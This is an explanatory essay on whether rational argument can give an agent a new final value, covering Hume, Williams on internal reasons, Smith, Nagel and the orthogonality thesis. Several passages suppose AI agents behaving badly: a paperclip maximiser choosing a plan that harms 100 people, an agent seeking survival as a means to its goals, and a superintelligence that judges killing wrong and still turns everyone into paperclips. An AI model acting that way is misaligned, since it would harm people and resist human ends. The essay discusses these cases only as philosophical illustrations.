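# Can rational argument make an agent value something its motivations do not already respond to?

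## What does it mean for an argument to move or to bind an agent?

Philosophers have disagreed since Plato about whether reasoning can change what people ultimately care about or only show them how to get what they already care about. The question belongs partly to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true, and partly to the theory of practical reason, the study of how people work out what to do. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have taken it up. Some expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to see what is right and want it for that reason, while others think a machine could understand morality perfectly well and still want something else.

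Suppose Anders keeps two dogs chained in an open yard through the winter. His neighbour argues that this is cruel. The cold causes the dogs pain, which is bad for them much as it is bad for anybody. A fence would serve the same purpose as the chain, and Anders could build one in a weekend. Anders follows each step of the argument and disputes none of the facts, but he doesn't care and leaves the dogs where they are. Nothing he wants responds to an animal's suffering. He isn't confused, short of information or fighting a temptation.

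### Causing, reasoning and binding

The question of whether an argument could "reach" Anders combines three questions. The causal question is whether words, or anything else, could make him care. The question of rational movement is whether reasoning could bring him to care, so that his new concern would be the result of thinking correctly. The question of bindingness is whether he has a reason to care, or at least to unchain the dogs, even if nothing ever changes him.

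For most human beings the answer to the causal question is probably yes, since all sorts of causes change what people like. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a 60-year-old patient who suddenly developed a distinct taste for Johnny Cash after doctors began stimulating his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward circuit. The stimulation gave him no reason to think better of the music. Suppose a similar device made Anders tender towards his dogs. He would care about them, but their pain would have played no part in the change, and a different setting might have made him fond of the chain instead. A drug that softened him would work in the same way.

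Rhetoric can work like this too. In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), the philosopher Bernard Williams discusses Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family presses him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, but his family might speak so movingly that he came to want to enlist and to believe he had a reason to. Williams points out that persuading him this way would not show that reason was on the family's side. That would require Owen to acquire the motivation because he was considering the matter correctly.

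Williams's own account of correct consideration starts from the agent's "subjective motivational set", or S, which is everything in the agent that can move him. S includes desires, but also loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, and none of it has to be selfish. A sound deliberative route is a path of correct reasoning, free of false belief, that leads from S to a motivation to act. So someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has, on Williams's view, no reason to mix the petrol with tonic, although he thinks he has one.

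The route can be less direct than finding the means to an end. Williams includes working out how to fit several aims into one life by taking them in order, deciding what would make an entertaining evening when one knows only that one wants entertainment, and imagining concretely what some outcome would be like. He accepts that this leaves no sharp line between rational thought and conversion. So a speech that got Anders to picture a night on the chain at fifteen below might count as reasoning, provided that the picture engaged something already in him, but a speech that worked on him only through its cadences would not. Many real speeches do both, so classifying them will often require judgement.

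Philosophers also disagree about where the reasoning has to begin. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) describes one view on which reasoning can only work out the implications of motives the agent already has, and another on which thinking about a reason can itself produce a motivation that nothing already in the agent supplied. Both views allow that reasoning can produce new motivations. They disagree about whether Anders, who starts with no concern for animals and nothing that leads to such concern, could come to care about them through reasoning.

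Whether an argument binds an agent depends on what philosophers call normative reasons. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not the agent acts on it. A motivating reason is one for which somebody actually acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister deciding whether to tax sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it. If she introduces it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, that is her motivating reason, but it doesn't count in favour of her doing so as minister. An example from Derek Parfit shows that each kind of reason can occur without the other. Someone jumps into a canal because of a mistaken belief, so he had a motivating reason to jump but no normative one. If he failed to notice that the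 canal was frozen, he also had a normative reason not to jump, which didn't motivate him because he didn't know about it.

An argument binds an agent if the considerations in it are normative reasons for that agent, whether or not they move the agent. Someone can owe a bill without having opened the envelope, and the neighbour may think Anders is in roughly that position towards his dogs. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is in that position. Calling Anders cruel doesn't settle the dispute, because even Williams, who doubts that reasons can be independent of motivation in this way, thinks it sensible to call an unmoved person cruel or selfish. He objects to the further charge that the person must be irrational.

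### Caring about something for its own sake

Suppose the neighbour stops appealing to cruelty and mentions vets' bills instead. Dogs left out in the cold fall ill and are expensive to treat, so the fence would pay for itself over two winters. Anders builds the fence. He would put the dogs back on the chain if treating them were free, so although the argument has moved him by good reasoning, it has not made him care about them.

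An agent gives something final value when it cares about the thing for its own sake, and instrumental value when it cares about the thing as a means to something else. Bostrom (2012) uses survival as an example in *The Superintelligent Will*. Humans often seem to place some final value on staying alive. A designer could build an artificial agent that placed no final value on survival, but the agent might still try to survive because doing so would help it achieve its goals. The two can look alike from the outside for a long time. Both sides of the debate accept that an argument can change an agent's instrumental values, but they disagree about whether it can give the agent a new final value.

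"Final" value also differs slightly from "intrinsic" value, although many writers use the words interchangeably. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, reserve "intrinsic" for value that depends on a thing's internal properties. If Anders treasures his grandfather's knife for its own sake because it was his grandfather's, and would not care about an identical knife from a shop, he gives it final value because of its history.

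An agent's motivations track a property when believing that something has it changes, by itself, how much the agent wants that thing. If Anders learns that a rusty tin box belonged to his grandfather, he wants it more, even with no further use for it in mind. His motivations track having belonged to his family. Learning that an animal is in pain does not change what he wants until somebody mentions the cost, so in that case his motivations track expense. The neighbour's original argument appealed to suffering, which Anders can detect as reliably as anyone but which his motivations do not track.

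An agent can be moved without acting. Wallace and Kiesewetter mention a person who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that it is time to get back to a conference paper. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) similarly separates motivation from intention, with the example of someone who feels compassion for homeless people without forming any plan to help. The example of Anders depends on his feeling nothing about the dogs. If he felt even a small pang and then went back indoors, he would be weaker-willed and much less puzzling.

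### Three claims called "internalism"

Most of the literature on people like Anders uses the words "internalism" and "externalism", and it uses them for several different disagreements.

Judgement internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges an act right necessarily has some motivation to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) notes that present-day defenders allow competing desires to outweigh this motivation, and depression or weakness of will to defeat it. Many also limit the link to people who are, say, practically rational or psychologically normal. Judgement externalists think the link, however common, is contingent because it depends on the person having a suitable desire. Suppose Anders tells the neighbour, "Yes, it's wrong," and feels nothing. An externalist can take him at his word and class him as an amoralist, someone who makes moral judgements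 but is not moved by them at all. A strict internalist will reply that he hasn't really made the judgement, and is perhaps only reporting what other people call wrong.

Reasons internalism concerns what reasons an agent has, whatever the agent judges. It holds that an agent has a reason to act only if deliberating soundly from what already moves it could motivate it to act. Williams defended this view. If he is right, and no sound route leads from Anders's S to unchaining the dogs, then Anders has no reason to unchain them. Reasons externalists hold that some reasons have no such link to the agent's motivations. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) gives Kant as the contrast, since he held that knowing something is the right thing to do is enough on its own to supply a reason to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons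 for Action* (2008) describes reasons internalism as a family of views that differ over which facts about motivation matter and how. Some authors use the name for a different claim, that if an act is wrong there must be a reason not to do it.

Universalist moral internalism makes the much more sweeping claim that what is right must motivate every mind that understands it. The name comes from Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page on the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, but the idea is far older. The philosopher J. L. Mackie found an extreme form of it in Plato, whose philosopher-kings can safely hold unchecked power because knowledge of the Good will drive them to pursue it, overruling any contrary inclination. Mackie thought that no such values exist. On the universalist view, Anders, as described, is impossible. If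 he really understood what was wrong with the chain, it would motivate him, so he must have missed something.

A philosopher can accept one of these views and reject the others. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung imagines a machine of vastly superhuman intelligence that announces that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. A judgement internalist can accept that such a machine is possible by denying that it made a sincere moral judgement. The internalist can therefore reject the universalist view, though Dung remarks that this is not comforting.

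A philosopher can accept either judgement internalism or reasons internalism and reject the other. One who accepts only judgement internalism might hold that Anders would feel some pull if he truly judged the chain wrong, and that the dogs' pain gives him a reason whether or not he makes that judgement. One who accepts only reasons internalism might take Anders's "it's wrong" as entirely sincere, and conclude that he has no reason to help the dogs because nothing in him leads towards helping them. That philosopher has to say that an act can be wrong for someone who has no reason to avoid it, a possibility that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with Philippa Foot.

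The universalist view does not require judgement internalism either, because understanding what is right requires being correct, while merely judging something right does not. A Platonist could hold that everyone who sees the Good pursues it, but that people with mistaken moral opinions have not seen it and may not be motivated by those opinions. The same Platonist could be an externalist about reasons outside morality, and think that a sick man has a reason to take his medicine even though he has no interest in his health and could not acquire one by reasoning.

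Writers on AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, often use "moral internalism" for the universalist view, while academic philosophers generally use it for judgement internalism. Bostrom considers the possibility of moral facts that necessarily motivate anybody who fully comprehends them. An online essay discussing the passage, *the domain of orthogonality*, calls this internalism, though Bostrom does not. Yudkowsky acknowledges the difference in usage, and coined the longer name because he knew of no standard one. He slightly misdescribes the academic view, though, as the view that a person who calls something right is claiming, among other things, that it motivates him. Judgement internalists usually hold that the person must actually be motivated, not that he claims to be. Some writing about AI, such as *Meta-ethics and AI*, keeps to the academic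 usage.

Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 41 per cent of the metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral internalism and 45 per cent towards externalism. These figures are about the link between a person's moral judgement and that person's motivation. A reader who takes "internalism" in the alignment sense would wrongly conclude that about two in five specialists hold the universalist view, which expects morality to motivate any mind clever enough to grasp it. Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are literally true, do not need that view either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a realist can grant that someone might grasp a moral fact and still have a motivational make-up that keeps the fact from moving them.

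### Two theories named after Hume

The term "Humean" needs the same care because two separate theories are named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, and scholars disagree about whether he held either.

The Humean theory of motivation is a theory about how minds work. It holds that every intentional act needs a desire as well as a belief, and that belief alone cannot produce the desire. Someone who believes that an antibiotic will cure an infection won't swallow it unless they also want to be cured, or want something else that the cure would bring. The theory implies that Anders's belief about the dogs' pain will never get him out into the yard unless he also has some relevant desire.

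The Humean theory of reasons holds that an agent's normative reasons, the considerations that count in favour of its doing something, all depend on its desires. If there will be dancing at a party, that is a reason to go for someone who loves to dance, but not for someone who detests it. On this theory, any reason Anders might have to build a fence also depends on his desires.

The philosopher Michael Smith accepts the Humean theory of motivation but rejects the Humean theory of reasons. He agrees that people need desires in order to act. But he expects that all agents, if they had full information and resolved the conflicts among their desires, would end up with the same desires wherever they had started, so what a person has reason to do doesn't depend on what that person happens to want now. It is also possible to reject the first theory and accept the second. Suppose Anders builds a fence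 only because he has come to believe he ought to, though he has no desire that a fence would satisfy. Someone who thinks a belief can motivate him in this way rejects the Humean theory of motivation, but can still hold that Anders had no reason to build the fence because he lacked such a desire.

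## Why do Humeans hold that reason alone cannot supply a new final value?

Humeans say that Anders won't unchain the dogs unless he has a desire that unchaining them would satisfy. They still have to explain why his neighbour's argument couldn't give him that desire. Hume gave his explanation in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), and later Humeans have mostly tried to repair it.

### Hume's arguments

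Moralists of Hume's time often described virtue as the victory of reason over passion, which then included desires and aversions as well as emotions like anger. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume set out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act or hold back a passion.

Hume holds that people reason either about relations between ideas, as they do in mathematics, or about matters of fact, which for practical purposes means causes and effects. Arithmetic alone motivates nobody; a merchant adds up his debts because he wants to know what sum will pay them. Conclusions about causes do change what people do, but Hume thinks they only extend a concern that is already there. Someone who dreads pain comes to dread whatever he learns will cause it. If he cared about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that one produces the other would not motivate him. So the neighbour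 can teach Anders that a night on the chain causes suffering, but this will motivate Anders only if he already minds suffering. Because Hume recognises no other kind of reasoning, he concludes that reason alone supplies no motives.

Hume's conclusion depends on his list of the kinds of reasoning being complete, and Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard think he left out reasoning about what to will, which has its own principles. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a later section of the *Treatise*, Hume also allows that reasoning can excite a passion by informing someone that a suitable object for it exists. A man who has never heard of mangoes can't want one, but he may want one badly after hearing a description. Humeans would say that the description engaged a taste for sweet fruit that he already had. Their opponents deny that every new desire depends on an existing motivation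 in this way.

Hume argues that because reason can't supply a motive, it can't resist one either. Only a contrary impulse can stop an impulse, so anything that can hold back a passion could also move a person on its own. He concludes that reason is "the slave of the passions". He explains the apparent struggle between reason and passion as a conflict between two passions, one of which is calm. Calm passions such as kindness to children and the love of life often guide people without much feeling, and people mistake them for reason because reasoning also involves little feeling.

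In a separate argument, Hume claims that no passion can conflict with reason, because passions can't be false. A belief is a kind of copy and is false when it doesn't match what it copies, but a passion copies nothing. Hume says that his being angry no more refers to anything else than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. He allows that people have some excuse for calling a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when it leads someone to choose means that won't work. Even then, the fault lies in the belief. For example, if he longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, the longing stops once someone convinces him that he is wrong about the taste. Without a false belief, there is nothing for reasoning to correct, which is why Hume says that he could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without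 going against reason. He says the same about choosing his own total ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness, so he isn't recommending selfishness.

In the later section Hume applies this to morality. He argues that moral rules can't be conclusions of reason, because moral opinions influence what people do and reason alone doesn't. The argument requires that moral opinions influence people by themselves, which is roughly what judgement internalists believe. Anybody who thinks Anders could sincerely call the chain wrong and feel nothing can reject that premise.

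Hume also argues against universalist moral internalism. He says it is "one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it", so a philosopher who has established what is right must still prove that this knowledge would influence every well-disposed mind, however much those minds differed otherwise. Hume thinks nobody can prove this, because people learn what causes what only from experience and should not extend such conclusions beyond it. This is a good challenge to the universalist, but failing to prove a connection does not show that there isn't one. A universalist could also say that the connection is part of what understanding morality means, in which case no experience of causes would be needed.

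Near the end of the same section, Hume remarks that writers on morality keep moving from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how the second could follow from the first. This point is now called "Hume's Law", although Millgram (1997) notes in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)* that the interpretation of the passage is controversial. On the usual reading, it concerns which statements follow from which, which is a separate matter from what moves people. Even if someone found a valid derivation of "Anders ought to unchain the dogs" from facts about dogs, Anders might accept every step and stay indoors. A plain description of a freezing dog may also upset somebody enough to act, whether or not such a derivation exists. So the gap between "is" and "ought" does not by itself show that argument cannot give anyone a new final value.

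### Direction of fit

Hume's comparison between anger and height is hard to accept. Anger is usually directed at somebody, and a desire for tea is about tea, but being tall isn't about anything. If desires represent things, Hume needs another reason for saying they can't be false.

Smith's (1987) argument in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* relies on a difference between beliefs and desires that philosophers call "direction of fit". They usually explain it with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two pieces of paper may carry exactly the same words. But if the list includes milk and the man buys beer instead, the mistake is in his shopping, whereas if the detective writes down milk when the man bought beer, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record because they are supposed to fit the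 world, and desires are like the list because a person with a desire tries to make the world fit it.

Smith explains the "direction of fit" metaphor by what beliefs and desires tend to do. When a person sees a dog in the yard, a belief that the yard is empty tends to disappear, but a desire that it be empty tends to persist and disposes the person to remove the dog. He then argues that anyone with a motivating reason has a goal, that having a goal means being in a state that the world is supposed to fit, and that such a state is a desire. He concludes that nobody acts for a reason without a desire.

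This account improves on Hume's because it lets desires be about things while still explaining why facts don't refute them. Wallace and Kiesewetter give the similar case of an intention to go shopping on Wednesday, which nobody would abandon just because they found they had not gone yet.

Some philosophers reply that one state could have both directions of fit. Smith calls this incoherent, because if a single state were both a belief that the yard is empty and a desire that it be empty, discovering that it was not empty would require the state to disappear and persist at once. But a single state could be a belief about one thing and a desire for another. It could be a belief that unchaining the dogs is right and a desire to unchain them, and seeing the dogs still chained would give no reason to lose either. A Humean can answer that people often keep such a belief after losing the desire.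 A depressed man may still believe that he should visit his friend when he has lost all desire to, which suggests that the belief and the desire were separate states all along.

A bigger limitation is that Smith's argument, if it works, shows that a desire is present whenever someone acts for a reason, but not where the desire came from. In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), Philip Pettit replied that Smith had neither brought out the central issue between the two sides nor settled it. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, addresses the gap by adding to the claim that every action needs a desire a second claim, that reasoning can end in a changed desire only if it also started from a desire. He calls this "Desire Out? Desire In!" and points out that Smith's version of the theory contains nothing like it. Anders's case depends on this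 second claim. If reasoning could produce a desire from beliefs alone, Anders would still go out to the yard with a desire, as Smith says he must, but the neighbour's argument would have given it to him.

### An agent that values only paperclips

The difference between changing an agent's beliefs and changing its final values is easiest to see in an agent with only one final value, such as one that wants only paperclips. For this agent, the utility of an outcome, meaning how much the agent wants it, is the number of paperclips in it. The agent can choose plan F, which makes 10 paperclips and harms 100 people, or plan G, which makes 8 and harms nobody. It ranks plans by expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of a plan's possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

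At first the agent knows only how many paperclips each plan makes, and it chooses F. Then someone tells it about the 100 people. The agent believes this, but F still makes 10 paperclips, so it still chooses F. Then someone shows it that the machinery for F breaks down half the time and then makes nothing. The expected utility of F is now 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and the agent switches to G.

| What the agent has learned | Expected utility of F | Expected utility of G | Choice |
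|---|---|---|---|
| F makes 10 paperclips, G makes 8 | 10 | 8 | F |
| F also harms 100 people | 10 | 8 | F |
| F fails half the time | 5 | 8 | G |

The news about the machinery cut the probability of getting 10 paperclips from 1 to 0.5. It didn't change the utilities, since 10 paperclips are still worth 10 to the agent. The agent would have stayed with F at any success rate above 80 per cent, whether F harmed a hundred people or a million.

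For the harm to count in itself, the utilities would have to change. Suppose the agent subtracted some amount *w* for each person harmed. If F worked reliably, it would then be worth 10 − 100*w*, and the agent would prefer G as soon as *w* was more than 0.02, or a fiftieth of a paperclip per person. Humeans hold that an agent with *w* at zero can't reason its way to even this small concern. It can only treat harm as evidence about paperclips. If it learned that injured people tend to get factories closed, and that F therefore had a 30 per cent chance of making nothing, the expected utility of F would fall to 7 and the agent would choose G. The vets' bills affected Anders in the same way.

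None of this proves the Humeans right, because the example assumes fixed utilities, and the expected utility formula doesn't specify where utilities come from or whether reasoning can change them. (An agent uncertain about what it ultimately valued would be a different case, since evidence could then bear on its values too.) Hume's opponents need a case in which reasoning moves *w* away from zero.

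### Desires that come from reasoning

The best-known attempt to show how this could happen is a short passage in Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), which Pigden quotes in full and attacks in *A Niggle at Nagel*. Nagel distinguishes unmotivated desires, such as hunger, which simply come over people, from motivated ones, which people arrive at by deliberating. Someone who wants to buy flour, for example, usually has a reason for wanting to. Nagel grants that anyone who acts for the sake of his future happiness must desire it, but he thinks we can say this only because the thought of future happiness moved him to act. On his view, the desire is a logically necessary condition of acting for that reason, and need not have helped to cause the action. Philippa Foot, who endorsed the argument, gave the example of a man who shops today because he will otherwise be hungry tomorrow.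 She accepted that he "wants" to avoid hunger, but thought the word only marks the direction in which he is motivated.

If this is right about a person's own future, it may also be right about other people's pain, and perhaps about dogs' pain. Anders's neighbour could then motivate him to spare the dogs even if he had no sympathy to begin with. We would say afterwards that Anders wanted to spare them, but his reasoning would have produced that desire.

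Pigden replies that Nagel's conclusion doesn't follow. Even if a description of what someone did logically implies that he had a certain desire, that desire may still have caused him to do it. Similarly, the fact that a woman has sunburn implies that the sun has shone on her, and the sun also caused the burn. Pigden concludes that Nagel has refuted, at most, one poor argument for the Humean view, that desires must be causes because we can always ascribe one. His reply seems right. Nagel hasn't shown that beliefs produce desires unaided, though the flaw in his argument doesn't rule it out.

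*Desire, Judgment, and Reason* discusses another response to the Humeans, which Nagel noticed but didn't adopt. On this view, every motivation involves a desire, as Humeans say, but people don't simply find themselves with desires before they begin to reason, and the desires can themselves be rationally assessed. Smith's argument from direction of fit doesn't count against this view, since its supporters agree with him that motivation always involves a desire. Warren Quinn, Joseph Raz and T. M. Scanlon also deny that desires come before reason, although Scanlon, as Sinhababu notes, doesn't think that every action involves a desire.

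Other opponents say that beliefs can motivate by themselves, as seems to happen when people run because they believe the building is on fire. Humeans answer that these people also want to live. Law's *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* describes the Humean view as the claim that beliefs have no intrinsic motivating force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some anti-Humeans think that a moral belief moves people directly, and others think that it produces a desire and the two motivate together. One Humean argument against both positions is that people with the same belief would then have the same motivation, and they often don't. Anti-Humeans reply that an unmoved person has suffered some cognitive failure, and certain virtue theorists limit the claim to beliefs that belong to a complete understanding of how to live. This protects the view from counterexamples like Anders,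 but makes it very hard to check unless there is an independent test of whether he has that understanding.

Stephen Darwall offers a more detailed case, which Sinhababu examines. Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town, only vaguely aware that people elsewhere are suffering. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States, who earn low wages, often develop brown lung disease, and face violence when they try to organise a union. Shocked, she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thinks her vivid awareness of the suffering was enough to move her. He argues that if she had already wanted to relieve suffering, she would have thought about it before.

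Sinhababu replies that strong desires can lie dormant. He very much wants his mother to be safe, but most days nothing brings this to mind. He also takes Roberta's shock as evidence of an earlier desire, since people feel this way when they find that something they are averse to is more common than they had supposed. He imagines another student, Pinkerton, who dislikes working-class people and enjoys seeing them humiliated. Pinkerton could watch the same film, picture everything just as vividly, and look for a summer job with the company's anti-union thugs.

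The comparison with Pinkerton shows fairly convincingly that the film's effect depends on something already in the viewer. Sinhababu admits that it doesn't show that this is a desire, but he argues that treating it as one makes for a simpler theory. Both sides accept that desires drive hungry and thirsty people, so a theory that explains Roberta in the same way needs fewer kinds of motivation. That is a reason to prefer the Humean explanation, but not a strong one if calling Roberta's earlier state a "desire" is only a matter of labelling.

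### Is "desire" just a name for whatever moves us?

The word "desire" can be stretched. When Smith considered the objection that hopes and wishes have the same direction of fit as desires, he restated his thesis in terms of "pro-attitudes", a broader term for states with that direction of fit. As lecture notes on his paper from MIT OpenCourseWare point out, if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then there is trivially a desire behind every act. The thesis would be true but would exclude nothing. Even if the neighbour had reasoned Anders into caring about the dogs without appealing to anything he already cared about, Humeans could still say that he acted on a desire.

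Sinhababu avoids this by saying what desires do besides moving people. They make people feel pleasure when satisfaction starts to look more likely, and displeasure when it starts to look less likely. They draw attention to whatever people associate with the thing desired, and they grow stronger when people picture it vividly. They can be positive desires, which bring delight or disappointment, or aversions, which bring relief or anxiety.

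Sinhababu tests this account on an apparent case of action without desire. A teacher who has promised to return her students' papers in the morning hears that her friends are going to a party. She stays in to mark the papers, and says that she is doing what she has to do, not what she wants to do. The thought of facing the students empty-handed makes her anxious, and finishing would be a relief, as Sinhababu would expect if an aversion to breaking her promise were moving her. People feel much the same when they move away from a swarm of bees, and nobody explains that by a belief about duty. If she had acted without any of these feelings or shifts of attention, her case would have been some evidence against the theory.

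Sinhababu's version of the theory could therefore turn out to be false. It also has a narrower scope, because he defends it only as a truth about human beings and thinks that agents with a different psychology are possible. Smith's argument is based on what it is to have a goal and is meant to cover any agent, but it allows reasoning to create the desire. So neither philosopher has shown that no possible agent could reason its way to a new final value from beliefs alone.

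### Can a Humean criticise a final desire?

Hume's remark about his finger suggests that Humeans cannot criticize any final desire, however horrible. Hubin largely accepts this in *Desires, Whims and Values*, where he defends a modern version of the Humean view. He thinks no basic desire is irrational in itself. A Humean can still call a basic desire immoral or imprudent, and can point out that someone would do better without it, given what else he wants.

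Hubin does think some desires deserve less respect than others. Walking home in the rain from a formal occasion, he might feel an urge to take off his shoes and stamp through the puddles. Nothing he cares about counts against it, so the urge gives him a reason to do it. An unwilling addict's craving is different because it conflicts with the values by which she defines who she is, and she may feel that it isn't fully her own. Hubin considers letting only a person's values generate reasons, but then the urge to stamp through puddles would give him no reason either. He prefers to let every desire generate reasons unless it conflicts with the person's values. So the addict's craving gives her no reason to satisfy it, however strong it is.

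This gives Humeans a way to criticise someone for acting on a desire, but the standard comes entirely from the person's own values. If Anders secretly valued being a kind man, Hubin could say that his wish to leave the dogs chained gave him no reason to do so. But Anders has no value of that sort, so his indifference doesn't conflict with anything he values.

Smith looked for a stronger test in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argued that people can criticise final desires for being too particular or for not forming a coherent and unified set, and he expected that everyone who reasoned well enough would end up wanting the same things. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) keeps these standards but gives up the argument that they would lead to agreement. Smith imagines two excellent philosophers who each weigh the other's views carefully and revise their own until everything fits. One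 ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist, and their final desires differ accordingly. We could not say which of them had reasoned from bad premises unless we already knew what is worth wanting, which their agreement was supposed to establish.

The paperclip agent passes these tests easily. Its one final desire is as general as a desire could be, and its desires could hardly be more coherent, since it has no other final desires to conflict with that one. Smith now thinks such an agent is still open to criticism, because an ideal agent would also want others to be able to pursue their own ends and would not want to interfere. He bases this on what it takes to be a good example of an agent, and presents it as an alternative to the Humean view.

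## Does having a reason depend on what the agent already cares about?

Even if Humeans are right that the neighbour's argument can't give Anders a new final value, he might still have a reason to unchain the dogs. The best-known argument that he wouldn't is in Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons*. Williams thinks the claim that someone has a reason to act can mean two things. On the internal interpretation, the claim is false if the act would serve nothing in the agent's motivational set, S, while on the external interpretation it can still be true. Williams works out the internal interpretation in detail and then asks whether an external claim could ever be true.

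### From desires to the motivational set

On the simplest internal interpretation, someone has a reason to do something if and only if doing it would serve one of their desires. Williams calls this the "sub-Humean" model because Hume's own views were more complicated.

The man who mistakes petrol for gin is a problem for this model. He wants to drink what is in the bottle, so the model implies that he has a reason to drink it, which is an odd thing to say. Williams denies that he has one. If the man drinks the petrol, we explain this just as we would if it were gin, by what he wanted and what he believed. That might seem to support saying he has a reason, but Williams thinks that statements about people's reasons concern their rationality as well as the explanation of their behaviour. So he holds that an element of S gives no reason if it depends on a false belief, as the man's desire to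 drink what is in this bottle does. It also gives no reason if the agent is wrong to think that the act would serve it, as the man is about his desire for gin.

People can also have internal reasons they don't know about. If a woman wants to catch a train and it leaves early today, she has a reason to hurry even if nobody has told her. Williams adds that the unknown fact must bear fairly closely on what the person does; otherwise we should say only that she would have a reason if she knew. He is also cautious about unconscious motives. Buried resentment may explain why a man keeps losing his brother's letters, but it gives him no reason to lose them unless losing them could be his answer to some question about what to do.

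Deliberation can change an agent's existing motivations (S) as well as draw on them. For Williams, a clear example of practical reasoning is concluding that one should do something because it is the cheapest or most pleasant way of getting what one wants. Other things the person cares about will influence that conclusion. Williams doesn't count just discovering that one thing causes another as practical reasoning. Deliberation can also remove desires. A man who longs to live alone on an island may lose the desire when he pictures February there, even if he has learned no new facts.

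Williams also considers someone who needs medicine but persistently and persuasively denies any interest in his health. If his indifference rests on no false belief and would survive deliberation, Williams accepts that he has no reason, in the internal sense, to take the medicine. But he says we seldom know that these conditions hold. People who insist that the man has a reason may suspect that at some level he wants to be well. The neighbour may suspect something similar about Anders. If so, the neighbour is making an optimistic claim about Anders's S, which could be wrong.

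Brunero's *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons* discusses Williams's example of a husband who is nasty to his wife and has no motive from which he could reason his way to being nicer. Williams concludes that this man has no reason to be nicer. This conclusion conflicts with an ordinary understanding of morality, on which moral obligations give people reasons regardless of what they want. Some philosophers have used Williams's view to defend either moral relativism or the theory that moral judgements are systematically mistaken. Others think the conflict is only apparent.

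### Owen Wingrave and the case against external reasons

Owen Wingrave's relatives think that the family's military tradition gives him a reason to join the army, and they wouldn't withdraw this claim if they learned that nothing he cares about could lead him to join. So they must mean that he has an external reason, rather than being optimistic about what he wants. Their example shows that external reasons don't have to be moral ones.

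Williams argues that if something is a reason for acting, someone could act for that reason, and it would then help explain what they did. Suppose the family tradition gives Owen a reason to enlist. This was already true while he hated the idea, so its truth alone can't explain why he enlists later. Only something that motivates him can explain that, most obviously his new belief that the tradition gives him a reason.

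Williams grants that this belief could move him. But a man who believes that family honour is a reason for acting is already disposed to act on it, and to approve and feel accordingly. His S now includes a motive for joining the army, so an internal reason statement is true of him. To find out what the external statement adds, Williams looks at how Owen could come to believe it.

Owen would have to acquire the motivation by coming to believe that he has a reason to enlist, and to believe it as a result of thinking correctly. Being carried away by his family's rhetoric wouldn't be enough. Williams concludes that the external statement must mean, or at least imply, that if Owen deliberated rationally he would come to be motivated to enlist, whatever he had wanted beforehand. Williams sees no way for this to be true, because Owen has to start deliberating from his existing motives, and by hypothesis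 none of them gives him a rational route to enlisting. If one did, he would have had an internal reason all along. Williams also denies that a general disposition to do whatever there is reason to do would provide that starting point.

Williams then raises a difficulty about what Owen's family mean when they say he has a reason to join the army. A philosopher who believes in external reasons may well think their statement is false. But the family almost certainly don't mean that rational deliberation would motivate Owen to join, which is roughly what Williams thinks an external statement has to mean. He takes this to be a problem for the believer in external reasons, who must explain why the same words mean something else when they are true. It could equally be a problem for Williams, because his analysis may be wrong if ordinary speakers don't mean this by "reason".

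### Reasoning, inspiration and conversion

The argument needs some limit on what Owen could reach by deliberating, but Williams declines to set one. He sees "no fixed boundaries" between rational thought, inspiration and conversion, because practical reasoning involves imagination. If it is unclear whether someone could get from his present S to a new motive, it is equally unclear whether he has the corresponding reason. Williams regards this vagueness as a merit of his theory and thinks reasons really are unclear in this way. He believes it is a problem only for his opponents, who want to call people irrational and so must say exactly what rationality requires.

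Lillehammer (2000), in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, replies that internalists must exclude some ways of changing one's desires, or their thesis will have no definite content. Smith thinks sound deliberation makes a person's desires more coherent and unified. Williams doesn't require this, so someone could have a reason on Smith's account but not on Williams's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six prominent proposals for the conditions under which a person's motivations show what reasons they have, ranging from having no relevant false beliefs to being ideally virtuous. Anders would presumably unchain the dogs if he were ideally virtuous, but he might not if he were only well informed.

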